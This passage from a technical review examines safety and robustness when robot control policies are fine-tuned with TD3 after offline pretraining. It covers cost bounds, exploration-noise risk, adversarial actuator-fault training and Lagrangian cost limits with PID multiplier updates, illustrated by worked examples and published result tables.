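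Achiam and colleagues bound the cost directly. Their theorem limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to a value η. After one CPO update, the new policy's discounted cost satisfies

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2η) · γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action and the old policy choose all later ones. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out once ε reaches about 0.07. Reducing η a hundredfold cuts the excess only by a factor of ten. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a bound with the same dependence on γ and notes that neither bound accounts for errors in the cost estimates. The theorem also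 gives no useful bound for a plain TD3 actor, because two deterministic policies that choose different actions have an infinite KL divergence.

The stated premises are also weaker than they look:

- If a policy fails in 3% of episodes, it still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 test episodes without a failure.
- A test normally runs the actor without exploration noise, but TD3 adds noise as soon as fine-tuning starts. The policy that acts is therefore not quite the policy that the team tested, even before the first update.
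- Small updates accumulate. Even TD3-C's tight limit would let an action cross most of its range over 200,000 steps.

### Overrated actions

The critic errors that cause policy collapse can also do harm, because TD3's actor update may lead the robot to take a dangerous action that the log doesn't cover. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that accumulated errors can give arbitrarily bad states a high estimated value.

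This route has the strongest evidence of the four, but the evidence is indirect because the experiments on policy collapse measured return rather than cost. On Hopper and Walker2d, a severe drop in return usually means that the robot falls more often, which suggests physical harm. But HalfCheetah's episodes always run to full length, and a low return may just mean that the robot runs slowly.

Fujimoto and colleagues also expect two parts of TD3 to make it safer. Taking the minimum of two critics favours states whose values the critics estimate consistently, and smoothing the target action favours actions that still work when slightly disturbed. Both effects depend on the reward. Smoothing can steer a robot away from an edge only if falling off reduces the return and the data contain some falls. The ablations of these parts measured return, so they don't show whether either part prevents unsafe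 events.

### Exploration noise

The noise that TD3 adds to each action can cause a violation even if the actor and critics are perfect. Suppose the actor's torque is 0.3 below the highest safe value. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, exceeding the margin takes a draw more than three standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of 0.00135. Over 1,000 independent steps, the probability of at least one such draw is

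1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

The assumption of independence matches TD3, which draws fresh noise at every step. The result is very sensitive to the ratio between the margin and the noise:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Safe margin | Chance per step | Chance in 1,000 steps | Chance in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.00135 | 74% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.00003 | 3% | 99.8% |
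| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0000003 | 0.03% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.000000001 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

Halving the noise makes the original margin safe for nearly the whole of a 200,000-step run, but it also halves how far the agent explores. Policy updates can also shrink the margin. If an update moves the torque 0.1 closer to the limit, the chance of exceeding it on each step rises about 17-fold, from 0.00135 to 0.023.

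The example pessimistically assumes that the robot is always 0.3 from danger. If it is that close for only 10 steps of each episode and can safely take any action the rest of the time, the risk is 1.3% per episode, which still adds up to 93% over 200 episodes. A heavy arm may also barely respond to a torque that lasts one step, so a single draw beyond the margin might do no damage. Noise that persisted over several steps would move such an arm further.

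This argument is based on arithmetic, not an experiment. Fujimoto and colleagues evaluated the policy every 5,000 steps with the noise switched off, so their learning curves cannot be used to test it. A test would have to count violations while the robot collects training data and compare runs that differ only in their noise.

### Forgotten avoidance

A pretrained policy may avoid a staircase because its offline data includes a few falls. If it keeps away from the stairs during fine-tuning, it collects no new data about them. If the replay buffer starts empty, the training batches no longer contain any falls, but every update still changes the weights that determine the critic's estimates near the stairs. Those estimates can drift upwards until the actor approaches the stairs.

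TD3's replay buffer and its networks, which share their weights across all states, are responsible. Keeping the offline data in the buffer should help if training batches include the falls often enough. With ten falls among a million transitions, only about one in 400 batches of 256 transitions would contain a fall.

Related experiments make this mechanism plausible. Wołczyk and colleagues' robot arm lost skills it was not practising, and Zhou and colleagues found that a critic's errors on the recorded data grew as those data made up a smaller share of training. Both groups fine-tuned with SAC-type algorithms, and neither counted how often an agent returned to a hazard it had learned to avoid, so extending their findings to hazard avoidance under TD3 is an inference.

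### Rules that the reward omits

People who operate machines follow many rules that are not in the reward. For example, a warehouse driver may always slow down near people, even though the reward counts only deliveries. The log then contains the careful behaviour but not the reason for it.

TD3+BC's behaviour-cloning penalty partly preserves such a rule. Suppose speed runs from 0 to 1, the drivers always passed people at 0.4, and the critic's estimate rises by 0.4 per unit of speed. With λ = 1, TD3+BC gives a speed of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, which is faster than any driver went. Under TD3, which has no such penalty, nothing in the objective limits the speed, so it rises to 1. Removing the penalty to help a robot adapt, as Ayabe and colleagues do, could also remove rules like this one.

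In this example, the critic correctly gives driving faster a higher value, since it does deliver more parcels. New data can correct the value of an overrated action, but here they only confirm that driving faster earns more reward. A more accurate critic or a smoother learning curve would not help.

*OmniSafe* (2023), which presents a software library for safe reinforcement learning, reports results for an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm on four simulated robots with a speed limit that the reward omitted. The average safety cost per episode ended between 834 and 919, against a target of 25. On the cheetah, the algorithm earned a return of about 5,188 at a cost of about 897. These agents learned from scratch, and reward alone did not teach them to respect the limit. Fine-tuning with TD3 might also make a pretrained agent abandon a limit that its data had obeyed, but this is an inference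 that these experiments did not test.

A team can write the missing rule as a cost, but a log without violations has no examples to learn that cost from. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn written descriptions of unsafe states into a cost function. They also learn a model of the environment from the log and use it to generate unsafe runs. This reduced violations in simulated tasks with several offline algorithms, though they did not fine-tune the policies online. Someone still has to think of the rule. Critics of constraints also point out, as Ray and colleagues concede, that a badly designed cost function can itself lead to unsafe behaviour.

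### Is a pretrained start safer than learning from scratch?

Fine-tuning is probably safer than learning from scratch if the pretrained policy is reasonably safe, because the agent can skip the stage in which it knows almost nothing. In Fujimoto and colleagues' runs, TD3 began with 1,000 or 10,000 steps of purely exploratory actions, depending on the robot. At 20 steps a second, 10,000 steps would mean more than eight minutes of such movement.

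Studies that measured cost during training also found many early violations. In two Safety Gym tasks, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that TRPO, its Lagrangian version and CPO repeatedly broke the safety constraint, especially early in training. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) reports that CPO and LAMBDA needed roughly 1.5 million steps to satisfy a cost limit of 25 on three tasks with extra obstacles. That would take a physical robot about 21 hours at 20 steps a second. The fine-tuning run by Luo, Kay and colleagues lasted 200,000 steps, so a pretrained agent could finish fine-tuning before an agent trained from scratch first met the limit.

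The pretrained and from-scratch runs come from different tasks and algorithms, however, and neither study of early violations included a pretrained agent for comparison. Early violations also don't occur with every algorithm trained from scratch, since the 2024 paper's own method, CERL, stayed within the limit throughout training.

A pretrained robot may fail less often than one learning from scratch but cause more damage when it does, because a team may let it work at full speed near people instead of keeping it behind a fence. A count of violations per step would miss this difference. If a team already has a working policy, the realistic alternative to fine-tuning is usually to leave that policy unchanged, with no exploration noise or updates. Fine-tuning may be riskier than leaving the policy unchanged even if it is safer than training from scratch.

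## Robustness to disturbances after fine-tuning

Robustness is how well a policy performs when its actions, its sensor readings or the physics of its environment differ from those in training. Motors wear, sensors drift and floors get wet, so leaving a working policy unchanged is cautious only while conditions stay the same. A high nominal score, measured in the undisturbed environment, doesn't guarantee robustness.

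Let J(π, δ) be the average return of policy π under a disturbance δ, so J(π, 0) is the nominal return. Robustness studies usually also report the average return over random disturbances up to some size, and the return under the worst disturbance of that size. Researchers search for the worst disturbance because they cannot test every one, so the true minimum return may be lower than the one they find.

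Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) measured all three quantities in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*. They trained TD3+BC on D4RL's expert datasets and TD3 online, then weakened or strengthened each joint's torque by up to 30% on Hopper and HalfCheetah and up to 50% on Ant. The table gives average returns over 1,000 episodes.

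| Robot | Algorithm | No fault | Random faults | Worst fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TD3+BC | 3,597 | 2,027 | 424 |
| Hopper | TD3 | 3,439 | 2,706 | 487 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3+BC | 11,713 | 9,034 | 1,227 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 7,076 | 5,801 | 3,713 |
| Ant | TD3+BC | 4,715 | 3,317 | −1,209 |
| Ant | TD3 | 5,154 | 3,349 | 685 |

Without faults, TD3+BC earned two-thirds more than TD3 on HalfCheetah, but under the worst fault it earned only a third as much. TD3+BC policies trained on medium data were more robust than those trained on expert data, with worst-fault returns of 3,568 on HalfCheetah and 1,206 on Ant. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues attribute this to the broader range of states and actions in the medium data. Speed may also matter on HalfCheetah, because the medium policy's return without faults was about half the expert policy's, and a slower gait may be easier to control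 with faulty torques. That explanation is weaker for Ant, where the returns without faults were close (4,194 for medium and 4,715 for expert).

### Why a policy trained on clean data fails when a motor weakens

Suppose the best torque in some state is 0.4, and the log records 0.4. If the motor wears and delivers only 80% of the commanded torque, the joint gets 0.32, and the policy would have to command 0.5 to compensate. But the behaviour-cloning penalty pulls the policy towards 0.4, and data from a healthy motor gives the critic no basis for assigning 0.5 a higher value. Ayabe and colleagues acknowledge that offline training could still work if the log already contained the compensating actions and their results.

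The robot has to act with a fault for the data to include the fault's effects. Editing the logged actions afterward doesn't add them. In their earlier evaluation, Ayabe and colleagues applied faults to the recorded actions and retrained, but the recorded rewards and next states still came from the original actions. Random changes made little difference, while the most harmful changes reduced TD3+BC's nominal return on Hopper from 3,597 to 353.

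### Adversarial fine-tuning with TD3

In October 2025, Ayabe and colleagues proposed doing this during fine-tuning. Their method has three stages:

1. TD3+BC pretrains a policy for five million updates on expert data from Hopper, HalfCheetah or Ant.
2. A search finds faults that do the most damage to this policy.
3. TD3 fine-tunes the policy for a million steps without the behaviour-cloning penalty, while some of its actions pass through these faults.

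The fault model multiplies each joint's torque by a constant:

ã = (1 + δ)a, with δ between −ε and ε

Each joint has its own δ, which stays fixed for the episode. As in the earlier evaluation, ε is 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.5 for Ant. An Ant motor may therefore deliver anything from 50% to 150% of the commanded torque, a range that covers more than wear. *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (2022) used the same search on Ant and found that the strongest attack increased torques, pushing the robot upwards too hard.

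The search method, differential evolution, needs only returns, not gradients. It starts with a population of random fault vectors. For each one, it creates a candidate by adding a scaled difference between two vectors to the most harmful vector so far, then mixing the result with the original joint by joint. It keeps whichever of the two gives the policy the lower average return. The earlier evaluation ran 30 generations with populations of 45 for Hopper, 90 for HalfCheetah and 120 for Ant. Even with a single full-length episode per candidate, the Ant search would take 3.6 million steps, more than the fine-tuning itself. Ayabe and colleagues call their method sample-efficient, but they count only the fine-tuning steps.

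The replay buffer stores the command *a* with the reward and next state that the faulty action ã produced. The critic therefore learns what a command achieves on a faulty robot. When a safety filter changes an action, the buffer should store the changed action, but the torque that a worn motor delivered is unknown, so the buffer stores the command instead.

The policy doesn't have this information either, since its inputs don't include δ. If the motor is healthy in some episodes and at 80% strength in others, no single command delivers 0.4 in both. A command of 0.45, for example, delivers 0.45 when the motor is healthy and 0.36 when it is weakened. The policy has to use a compromise like this or react to how the joints move. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) instead gives the policy an estimate of each joint's remaining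 strength. In simulation, this policy did better on the main measures than one trained with the same kind of degradation but without the estimate.

### How often the faults occur

In the main comparison, Ayabe and colleagues fixed the probability of a fault, q, at 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for the other two robots. They describe q as a probability per episode, but their pseudocode applies it at each time step. Anyone reproducing the work has to choose one interpretation, because a motor that is weak for a whole episode poses a different problem from one that weakens intermittently.

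They also tested two curricula, which change q during training. The linear one raises q at a constant rate. The adaptive one evaluates the policy at intervals under the current q and applies

q ← q + η(R̄ₙ − R̄ₙ₋₁), kept between 0 and 1

where R̄ₙ is a moving average of the normalised score that gives 90% of its weight to the latest evaluation. The step size η is 1.0 for Hopper, 0.7 for HalfCheetah and 0.3 for Ant. As long as q stays off its limits, the increments add up to

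qₙ = q₀ + η(R̄ₙ − R̄₀)

so q simply follows the score. If scores are divided by 100, an improvement of 40 points raises q by 0.4 on Hopper and by 0.12 on Ant. More faults lower the measured score, which brings q back down.

Ayabe and colleagues prove that a small enough change in q doesn't reduce the expected return. The proof assumes that training at a fixed q doesn't reduce it either, an assumption that fails when the policy collapses. Their learning curves typically show an initial drop followed by a quick recovery.

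### Scores with and without faults

The table gives normalised scores with fixed q, averaged over five runs of 100 test episodes each. "From scratch" means online training with adversarial faults and no pretraining. The last three columns give scores for fine-tuning the pretrained policy, and differ in the faults applied during fine-tuning.

| Robot and test | Pretrained only | From scratch | Fine-tuned, no faults | Fine-tuned, random faults | Fine-tuned, adversarial faults |
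|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, normal | 111.1 | 80.9 | 88.5 | 102.5 | 84.3 |
| Hopper, random | 62.9 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| Hopper, adversarial | 13.7 | 57.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah, normal | 96.6 | 34.2 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 89.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 75.0 | 30.5 | 73.4 | 82.7 | 73.8 |
| HalfCheetah, adversarial | 12.1 | 27.6 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant, normal | 119.9 | 34.4 | 127.7 | 134.2 | 130.0 |
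| Ant, random | 86.6 | 31.8 | 103.4 | 104.6 | 99.6 |
| Ant, adversarial | −21.0 | 24.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

Adversarial fine-tuning gave the best score under adversarial faults on every robot. But fine-tuning without faults achieved about two-thirds of the improvement on HalfCheetah and nearly half on Ant. On Hopper it achieved almost none, although TD3's target smoothing is meant to favour actions that still work when slightly disturbed. One likely reason is that smoothing uses fresh noise at each update, whereas these faults push the same way for a whole episode.

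Fine-tuning with random faults is a serious alternative to adversarial fine-tuning because it needs no search. It produced the highest scores in all three random tests, and on HalfCheetah it came within four points of adversarial fine-tuning in the adversarial test. The agents trained from scratch on HalfCheetah and Ant scored only about 34 even without faults, so they hadn't learned the task well. Their results show that pretraining helps when training is limited, but not how robust online training can eventually become.

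The adversarial scores of the fine-tuned policies are probably too favourable. Ayabe and colleagues computed new faults for testing, but again searched for those that most hurt the pretrained policy rather than the fine-tuned ones. A search against a fine-tuned policy might find a fault that lowers its score much further. The published standard errors, mostly below 2 points, are also calculated as if the 500 episodes were independent, although they come from only five training runs.

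### Keeping the behaviour-cloning penalty

Ayabe and colleagues repeated the adversarial fine-tuning with the penalty kept in. Performance improved more slowly and ended slightly lower on all three robots. This supports removing the penalty when commands have to change, but the disadvantage of keeping it was small. The main reason to keep the penalty is to reduce the early drop, but they don't report the size of that reduction in this comparison.

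The penalty also pulled the policy towards data that was not clean. Hopper's buffer started empty, and the buffers for HalfCheetah and Ant started with a tenth of the offline dataset, so the penalty soon pulled the policy mainly towards its own recent commands. In the other tests of the offline data, using more than a tenth of it brought no further benefit on HalfCheetah and Ant, and Hopper did better with little or none.

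### Does robustness cost nominal performance?

Hopper's nominal score fell by 27 points after adversarial fine-tuning, but it also fell by 23 points after fine-tuning without faults, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning an already expert policy. On HalfCheetah, the faults accounted for 3 of the 7 points lost. Ant's nominal score rose.

The curricula ran for up to three million steps. Each cell lists scores after one, two and three million.

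| Robot and test | Linear | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, normal | 95.1, 86.8, 76.5 | 100.2, 75.0, 97.5 |
| Hopper, adversarial | 30.7, 85.2, 79.1 | 87.9, 88.2, 81.5 |
| HalfCheetah, normal | 91.7, 91.9, 88.7 | 89.0, 93.8, 93.0 |
| HalfCheetah, adversarial | 58.7, 72.4, 76.4 | 63.4, 69.2, 75.1 |
| Ant, normal | 125.0, 130.5, 123.7 | 124.8, 131.0, 130.8 |
| Ant, adversarial | 84.6, 104.2, 117.7 | 98.2, 115.7, 118.5 |

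At three million steps, the adaptive curriculum had the better nominal score on every robot and similar adversarial scores. Ayabe and colleagues conclude that it avoids the trade-off. The Hopper results are less convincing because the adaptive curriculum was 12 points behind at two million steps and 21 ahead at three million. The researchers also chose the curriculum's settings by the average score over the same three kinds of test, and they report fixed q only at one million steps.

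Hopper lost more nominal performance with a different pair of algorithms. After IQL pretraining and three million steps of SAC with the adaptive curriculum, its adversarial score rose from 15.8 to 66.9, while its nominal score dropped from 107.6 to 73.6. That drop is about a third of the original score, though Ayabe and colleagues call it slight. HalfCheetah and Ant improved on both measures. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which training with adversarial actions did not reduce nominal performance, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

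### Do the gains carry over to other disturbances?

Adversarial fine-tuning helped against random faults on Hopper and Ant but not on HalfCheetah, where the score went from 75.0 to 73.8. A harder test uses faults that change at every time step. The attacker follows the critic's gradient for five small steps to find the torque changes that most reduce the estimated value. The limits on δ are the same as before. These are the scores under such an attack after three million steps of fine-tuning:

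| Robot | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned on constant faults | Fine-tuned on changing faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11.8 | 73.0 | 85.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 35.2 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| Ant | 72.1 | 49.6 | 97.1 |

On Ant, training against constant faults made the policy more vulnerable to changing ones. Training on changing faults helped on all three robots, but it lowered HalfCheetah's nominal score from 96.6 to 70.1. A team therefore needs to know which disturbances its robot is likely to face. These attacks also targeted the pretrained policy, so stronger ones may exist.

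### Earlier methods based on smoothness and uncertainty

Older work under the name "robust" mostly addressed other problems. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, studied offline policies with faulty sensor readings. They trained the critics and the policy to give similar outputs for a recorded state *s* and a slightly altered state ŝ. For the critics, the loss is based on

max over nearby ŝ of (Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a))²

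with more weight on overestimates. Smoothness alone can spread high values into states the data don't cover, so they also lowered the estimates there in proportion to the disagreement among ten critics. The resulting policies resisted sensor attacks better than two other ensemble methods. The penalty on disagreement contributed most.

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023) extended this approach to fine-tuning in *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*. Their algorithm, RO2O, builds on SAC and uses the same losses offline and online. By "robust" they mean resistant to the shift from offline to online data. In one test, they pretrained on expert HalfCheetah data and then trained on added medium data. RO2O's performance dropped less than that of CQL and IQL, and only RO2O recovered. In ablations, the penalty on disagreement was essential offline but hardly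 mattered online, where smoothing still helped. Training took nearly three times as long per update as SAC with ten critics.

Wen and colleagues didn't test weakened actuators, and their method and adversarial fine-tuning haven't been evaluated on the same test. A smooth policy suits small sensor errors because the right action barely changes when the reading is slightly off. A weak motor requires a different action in the same state, and smoothness doesn't help the policy find it. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) addresses a different problem, training on corrupted data.

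### From simulated faults to a real machine

Ayabe and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, with torque multipliers as the only disturbance. Their method doesn't cover delays between a command and its effect, or saturation, where a motor reaches its maximum torque. Saturation limits how much any policy can compensate. For example, if a motor delivers 70% of the commanded torque and commands cannot exceed 1, the torque cannot exceed 0.7. In their earlier evaluation, Ayabe and colleagues warned that actuator lag could make an offline policy fail catastrophically on hardware. The fine-tuning runs didn't test actuator lag, faulty sensors, or faults that begin halfway through an episode.

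Running the procedure on a physical robot would be dangerous. To find the faults that make the robot perform worst, the search must run the robot with each candidate fault. At 20 steps a second, one full-length episode for each of Ant's 3,600 candidates would take 50 hours. Fine-tuning would then repeat the most harmful faults during the policy's initial drop in performance. Strengthened torques could also damage joints that weakened torques would not. A team can search and train in a simulator instead, but the policy then learns to compensate for simulated faults, and the real motor may fail differently.

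## Fine-tuning under a cost limit

The robustness experiments scored policies by return and did not measure costs. If a team has written a safety rule as a cost with a limit, TD3 needs three additions to take it into account:

1. A cost critic learns to predict future cost, with the target c + γQ_cost(s′, π(s′)).
2. The actor maximises Q_reward(s, π(s)) − λQ_cost(s, π(s)), where the Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much reward one unit of cost is worth.
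3. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the measured average cost C with the limit d and applies λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η is the update rate.

Suppose a robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, and an episode at that speed has a return of 52v and a cost of 80v². With a cost limit of 20, the best permitted speed is 0.5. If both critics are accurate, the speed the actor chooses depends on λ as follows:

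| λ | Speed | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 52 | 80 |
| 0.325 | 1 | 52 | 80 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 26 | 20 |
| 1.3 | 0.25 | 13 | 5 |
| 1,500 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | Almost 0 |

Only λ = 0.65 gives the right speed. That value depends on the limit and on the scales of reward and cost, so the algorithm has to find it while the robot acts.

### Why the lower of two cost estimates errs towards danger

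TD3 takes the lower of two critics' value estimates because its actor drifts towards actions whose value is overestimated. An actor trained to keep cost low also drifts towards actions whose cost is underestimated, and taking the lower cost estimate makes this worse. Suppose an action's true cost is 20, and each of two independent critics is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. The lower estimate averages 17.5 and the higher one 22.5. A programmer who adapts TD3's reward critics to estimate cost therefore has to change the minimum to a maximum.

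The TD3-Lagrangian code in the OmniSafe library (2023) avoids this mistake but does not correct underestimation. It trains a single cost critic on the plain target given above. It uses the minimum and the smoothed target action only for the reward critics, so the actor can settle on an action where the predicted cost has a narrow, false dip. The cost target also takes the next action from the current actor instead of its slowly changing copy.

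OmniSafe updates λ from the measured cost of episodes, so collisions raise it even if the cost critic didn't predict them. But in the actor's update, λ only multiplies the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action. In states where the critic predicts the same cost for every action, that slope is zero, so cost has no effect on the actor's update there, however high λ is.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the cost estimate in the actor's objective with an upper confidence bound, a deliberately high estimate that allows for the critic's uncertainty. *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (2025) uses twin cost critics to estimate violations conservatively and a second network to scale the task policy's actions according to the predicted cost. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*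 (2023) reports that TD3 and SAC struggled to learn in Safety Gym without periodic resets, especially as the weight on cost grew.

### Direct fine-tuning from a safe pretrained policy

*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studied both stages under a cost limit. Policies were pretrained with CPQ, an offline algorithm that raises the predicted cost of actions absent from the logged data, and fine-tuned with a Lagrangian version of SAC. One of the tasks, BallCircle, rewards a simulated ball for moving in a circle, with a cost limit of 20. The pretrained policy had a return of 166 and a cost of 11. After 100 updates of direct fine-tuning, the return had fallen to 55 and the cost to zero. After 500 updates the return was 177, compared with 242 for an agent trained from scratch.

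Chen and colleagues attribute this caution to the cost critic. Most recorded steps have zero cost, so the critic predicts very little cost for familiar behaviour, while CPQ's training has inflated its predictions for everything else. The actor therefore stays with familiar behaviour and leaves most of its cost allowance unused, even though better options exist.

Their other results show that direct fine-tuning can also fail in the opposite direction, by exceeding the cost limit. After the first fifth of training, the average cost was above the limit on four of the six tasks in their main table, and on HalfCheetah it was 180.5, nine times the limit.

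### Realigning both critics

Chen and colleagues' method, Marvel, freezes the pretrained policy and retrains both critics on the recorded data with the online targets before the agent acts. For the reward critic, this is essentially O2TD3's re-evaluation step. Because Marvel uses SAC, it also adds a bonus for randomness to both targets, which raises the estimated reward and cost where the policy is uncertain.

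Chen and colleagues tested the critics by comparing how the critics ranked state-action pairs with the returns and costs that followed when the policy ran from those pairs. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is interpreted like Kendall's τ and is negative when a critic tends to rank pairs in the reverse of the correct order.

| Critic | Recorded pairs, before → after | Random pairs, before → after |
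|---|---|---|
| BallCircle, reward | −0.39 → 0.83 | −0.24 → 0.57 |
| BallCircle, cost | 0.17 → 0.83 | −0.25 → 0.36 |
| CarRun, reward | −0.51 → 0.83 | −0.11 → −0.01 |
| CarRun, cost | −0.43 → 0.49 | −0.24 → 0.13 |

Realignment helped a great deal on recorded pairs, but the CarRun critics still ranked random pairs little better than chance. Many of these random pairs lie outside the data, and the robot is likely to encounter unfamiliar pairs like these during fine-tuning.

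Both critics needed realignment. In BallCircle, the full method ended with a return of 604, but realigning only the reward critic gave 365 and realigning only the cost critic gave 64. When Chen and colleagues started the realignment from random weights instead of the pretrained critics, the return was 1 and the cost was 51. This result favours keeping the pretrained critics, though it comes from one task.

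### The multiplier mismatch

Offline pretraining does not provide a λ that can be used for fine-tuning. In BallCircle, the offline algorithm BEAR-Lagrangian produced a λ of about 1,500, while fine-tuning with SAC needed only about 0.65.

Suppose a team carries over the offline value of λ, with an update rate of 0.01 and a limit of 20. The robot becomes so cautious that its measured cost is zero, so each update lowers λ by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. At that rate, λ takes about 7,500 updates to fall to 0.65. Chen and colleagues' BallCircle runs lasted 500 updates, after which λ would still be 1,400 and the robot in the speed example would barely have moved.

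Cost can't be negative, so λ can fall by at most η times the limit per update. A limit of 1 would lengthen the descent to about 150,000 updates, and with a limit of zero λ could never fall.

Starting too low causes violations instead. If λ stays above zero after the first update, adding up the update rule over a whole run gives

total measured cost above the limit = (final λ − starting λ)/η

where costs below the limit count as negative. To bring λ from 0 to 0.65 at a rate of 0.01, the updates have to record a net excess of 65. At a rate of 0.001, the excess is 650. If each update averages three episodes, the actual excess is three times as large, or 195 and 1,950. A better actor can't avoid this, because only violations raise λ. A higher rate reduces the excess but makes λ more likely to overshoot.

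*Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for another public library, SafePO, gives λ a starting value of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035, with updates made by the Adam optimiser. Adam rescales its steps, so under steady violations λ rises by roughly 0.035 per update whether the robot exceeds the limit by 5 or by 500. It would take about 19 updates to reach 0.65.

After realigning the critics, Chen and colleagues compared a λ that started at zero with one that started at a good value they had found by experiment. Starting at zero led to substantial violations and slower learning. Realignment increases the need for a suitable λ, because it makes the policy explore more.

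Loading a pretrained policy into OmniSafe's TD3-Lagrangian code adds two hazards. The code keeps λ at its starting value for a set number of warm-up epochs, and the training loop begins with random actions. Both settings are intended for training from scratch.

### A faster rule for λ

Marvel discards the offline value and computes λ with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in engineering. With e = C − d for the excess cost, the rule is

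λ = max(0, K_P·e + I + K_D·D)

- The proportional term K_P·e responds to the current excess, smoothed over recent updates, and disappears once the cost is back at the limit.
- The integral term follows I ← max(0, I + K_I·e), which is the ordinary λ rule.
- The derivative term uses D, the rise in smoothed cost over the last few updates, or zero if the cost has fallen.

The derivative term can raise λ before the cost exceeds the limit. If the smoothed cost rises from 5 to 15 under a limit of 20, with K_P and K_D both 0.01 and the integral I still at zero, λ becomes −0.05 + 0.10 = 0.05, whereas the ordinary rule would leave it at zero.

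Marvel also adapts the three weights. It multiplies K_P by

1 + α(C̄ − d)/C̄

where C̄ is the recent average cost and α a constant, and treats K_I in the same way. Both weights therefore grow while the cost is above the limit and shrink while it is below. K_D grows when the cost fluctuates and never shrinks. All three stay between a tenth and ten times their starting values. The formula divides by the average cost, so code for a robot that commits no violations has to handle a division by zero.

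In the ablations, the cost took much longer to come down when the critics were realigned but the ordinary λ rule was kept. With fixed PID weights, the average cost came close to the limit, but individual measurements were often well above it. The adaptive rule without realignment did about as badly as direct fine-tuning.

### Returns and costs with Marvel

Chen and colleagues tested Marvel on ten simulated tasks with five seeds each. The table gives return / cost for six of them, a fifth of the way through training and at the end. The cost limit is 20 throughout.

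| Task | Pretrained | Marvel | Direct fine-tuning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11 | 580 / 19 → 604 / 20 | 55 / 0 → 177 / 19 | 171 / 89 → 242 / 11 |
| BallRun | 262 / 3 | 276 / 6 → 307 / 6 | 346 / 22 → 132 / 23 | 1,056 / 75 → 315 / 6 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14 | 331 / 19 → 341 / 20 | 73 / 71 → 142 / 24 | 49 / 16 → 115 / 13 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72 | 538 / 17 → 548 / 18 | 384 / 64 → 391 / 17 | 337 / 74 → 293 / 7 |
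| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39 | 4.0 / 0 → 5.6 / 1 | 1.1 / 0 → 1.3 / 0 | 1.2 / 0 → 1.5 / 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17 | 1,344 / 19 → 1,545 / 20 | 1,696 / 181 → 974 / 15 | 39 / 0 → 1,074 / 29 |

Every method in the comparison used the adaptive PID rule, so Marvel's lead over direct fine-tuning comes from the realigned critics. Marvel also did better than most of the other baselines, which included the perturbation method of Zhang, Liu and colleagues and two methods, JSRL and PEX, that use the pretrained policy to guide exploration. The exceptions were the agent trained from scratch, which finished slightly ahead on BallRun, and PEX, which did so on AntCircle.

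In BallCircle and CarCircle, Marvel was close to its best performance after only 20 updates (60 episodes). But the table gives little information about safety during those first episodes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cost can spike at the start. When they pretrained on CarRun with BEAR-Lagrangian instead of CPQ, Marvel's cost was still 60, three times the limit, after a fifth of the training. It ended at 19.

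### Using these methods with TD3

The PID rule uses only measured costs, so it works unchanged with a deterministic actor. Realignment also works, because its targets require only the frozen policy's next action. The bonus for randomness must be removed, since a deterministic policy has no finite log-probability. Removing it from Marvel in BallCircle lowered the final return from 604 to 511, which is still far above direct fine-tuning. After TD3+BC, the reward critic needs no realignment, but the team has to train a cost critic from the log.

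The remaining overestimation is a larger difficulty. Chen and colleagues found that realigned critics tend to be overoptimistic about unrecorded actions, which they consider useful early in fine-tuning because it encourages exploration. In TD3, the same error can cause policy collapse, as it did with the re-evaluated critics of Luo, Xie and colleagues. A TD3 version of Marvel would probably also need alignment or a limit on how far the actor moves.

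Results for TD3 under a cost limit do exist, but only for training from scratch. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* reports these returns and costs for robots with a speed limit, after a million steps and with a cost limit of 25:

| Robot | TD3 | TD3, ordinary λ rule | TD3, PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,247 / 913 | 1,944 / 63 | 2,410 / 45 |
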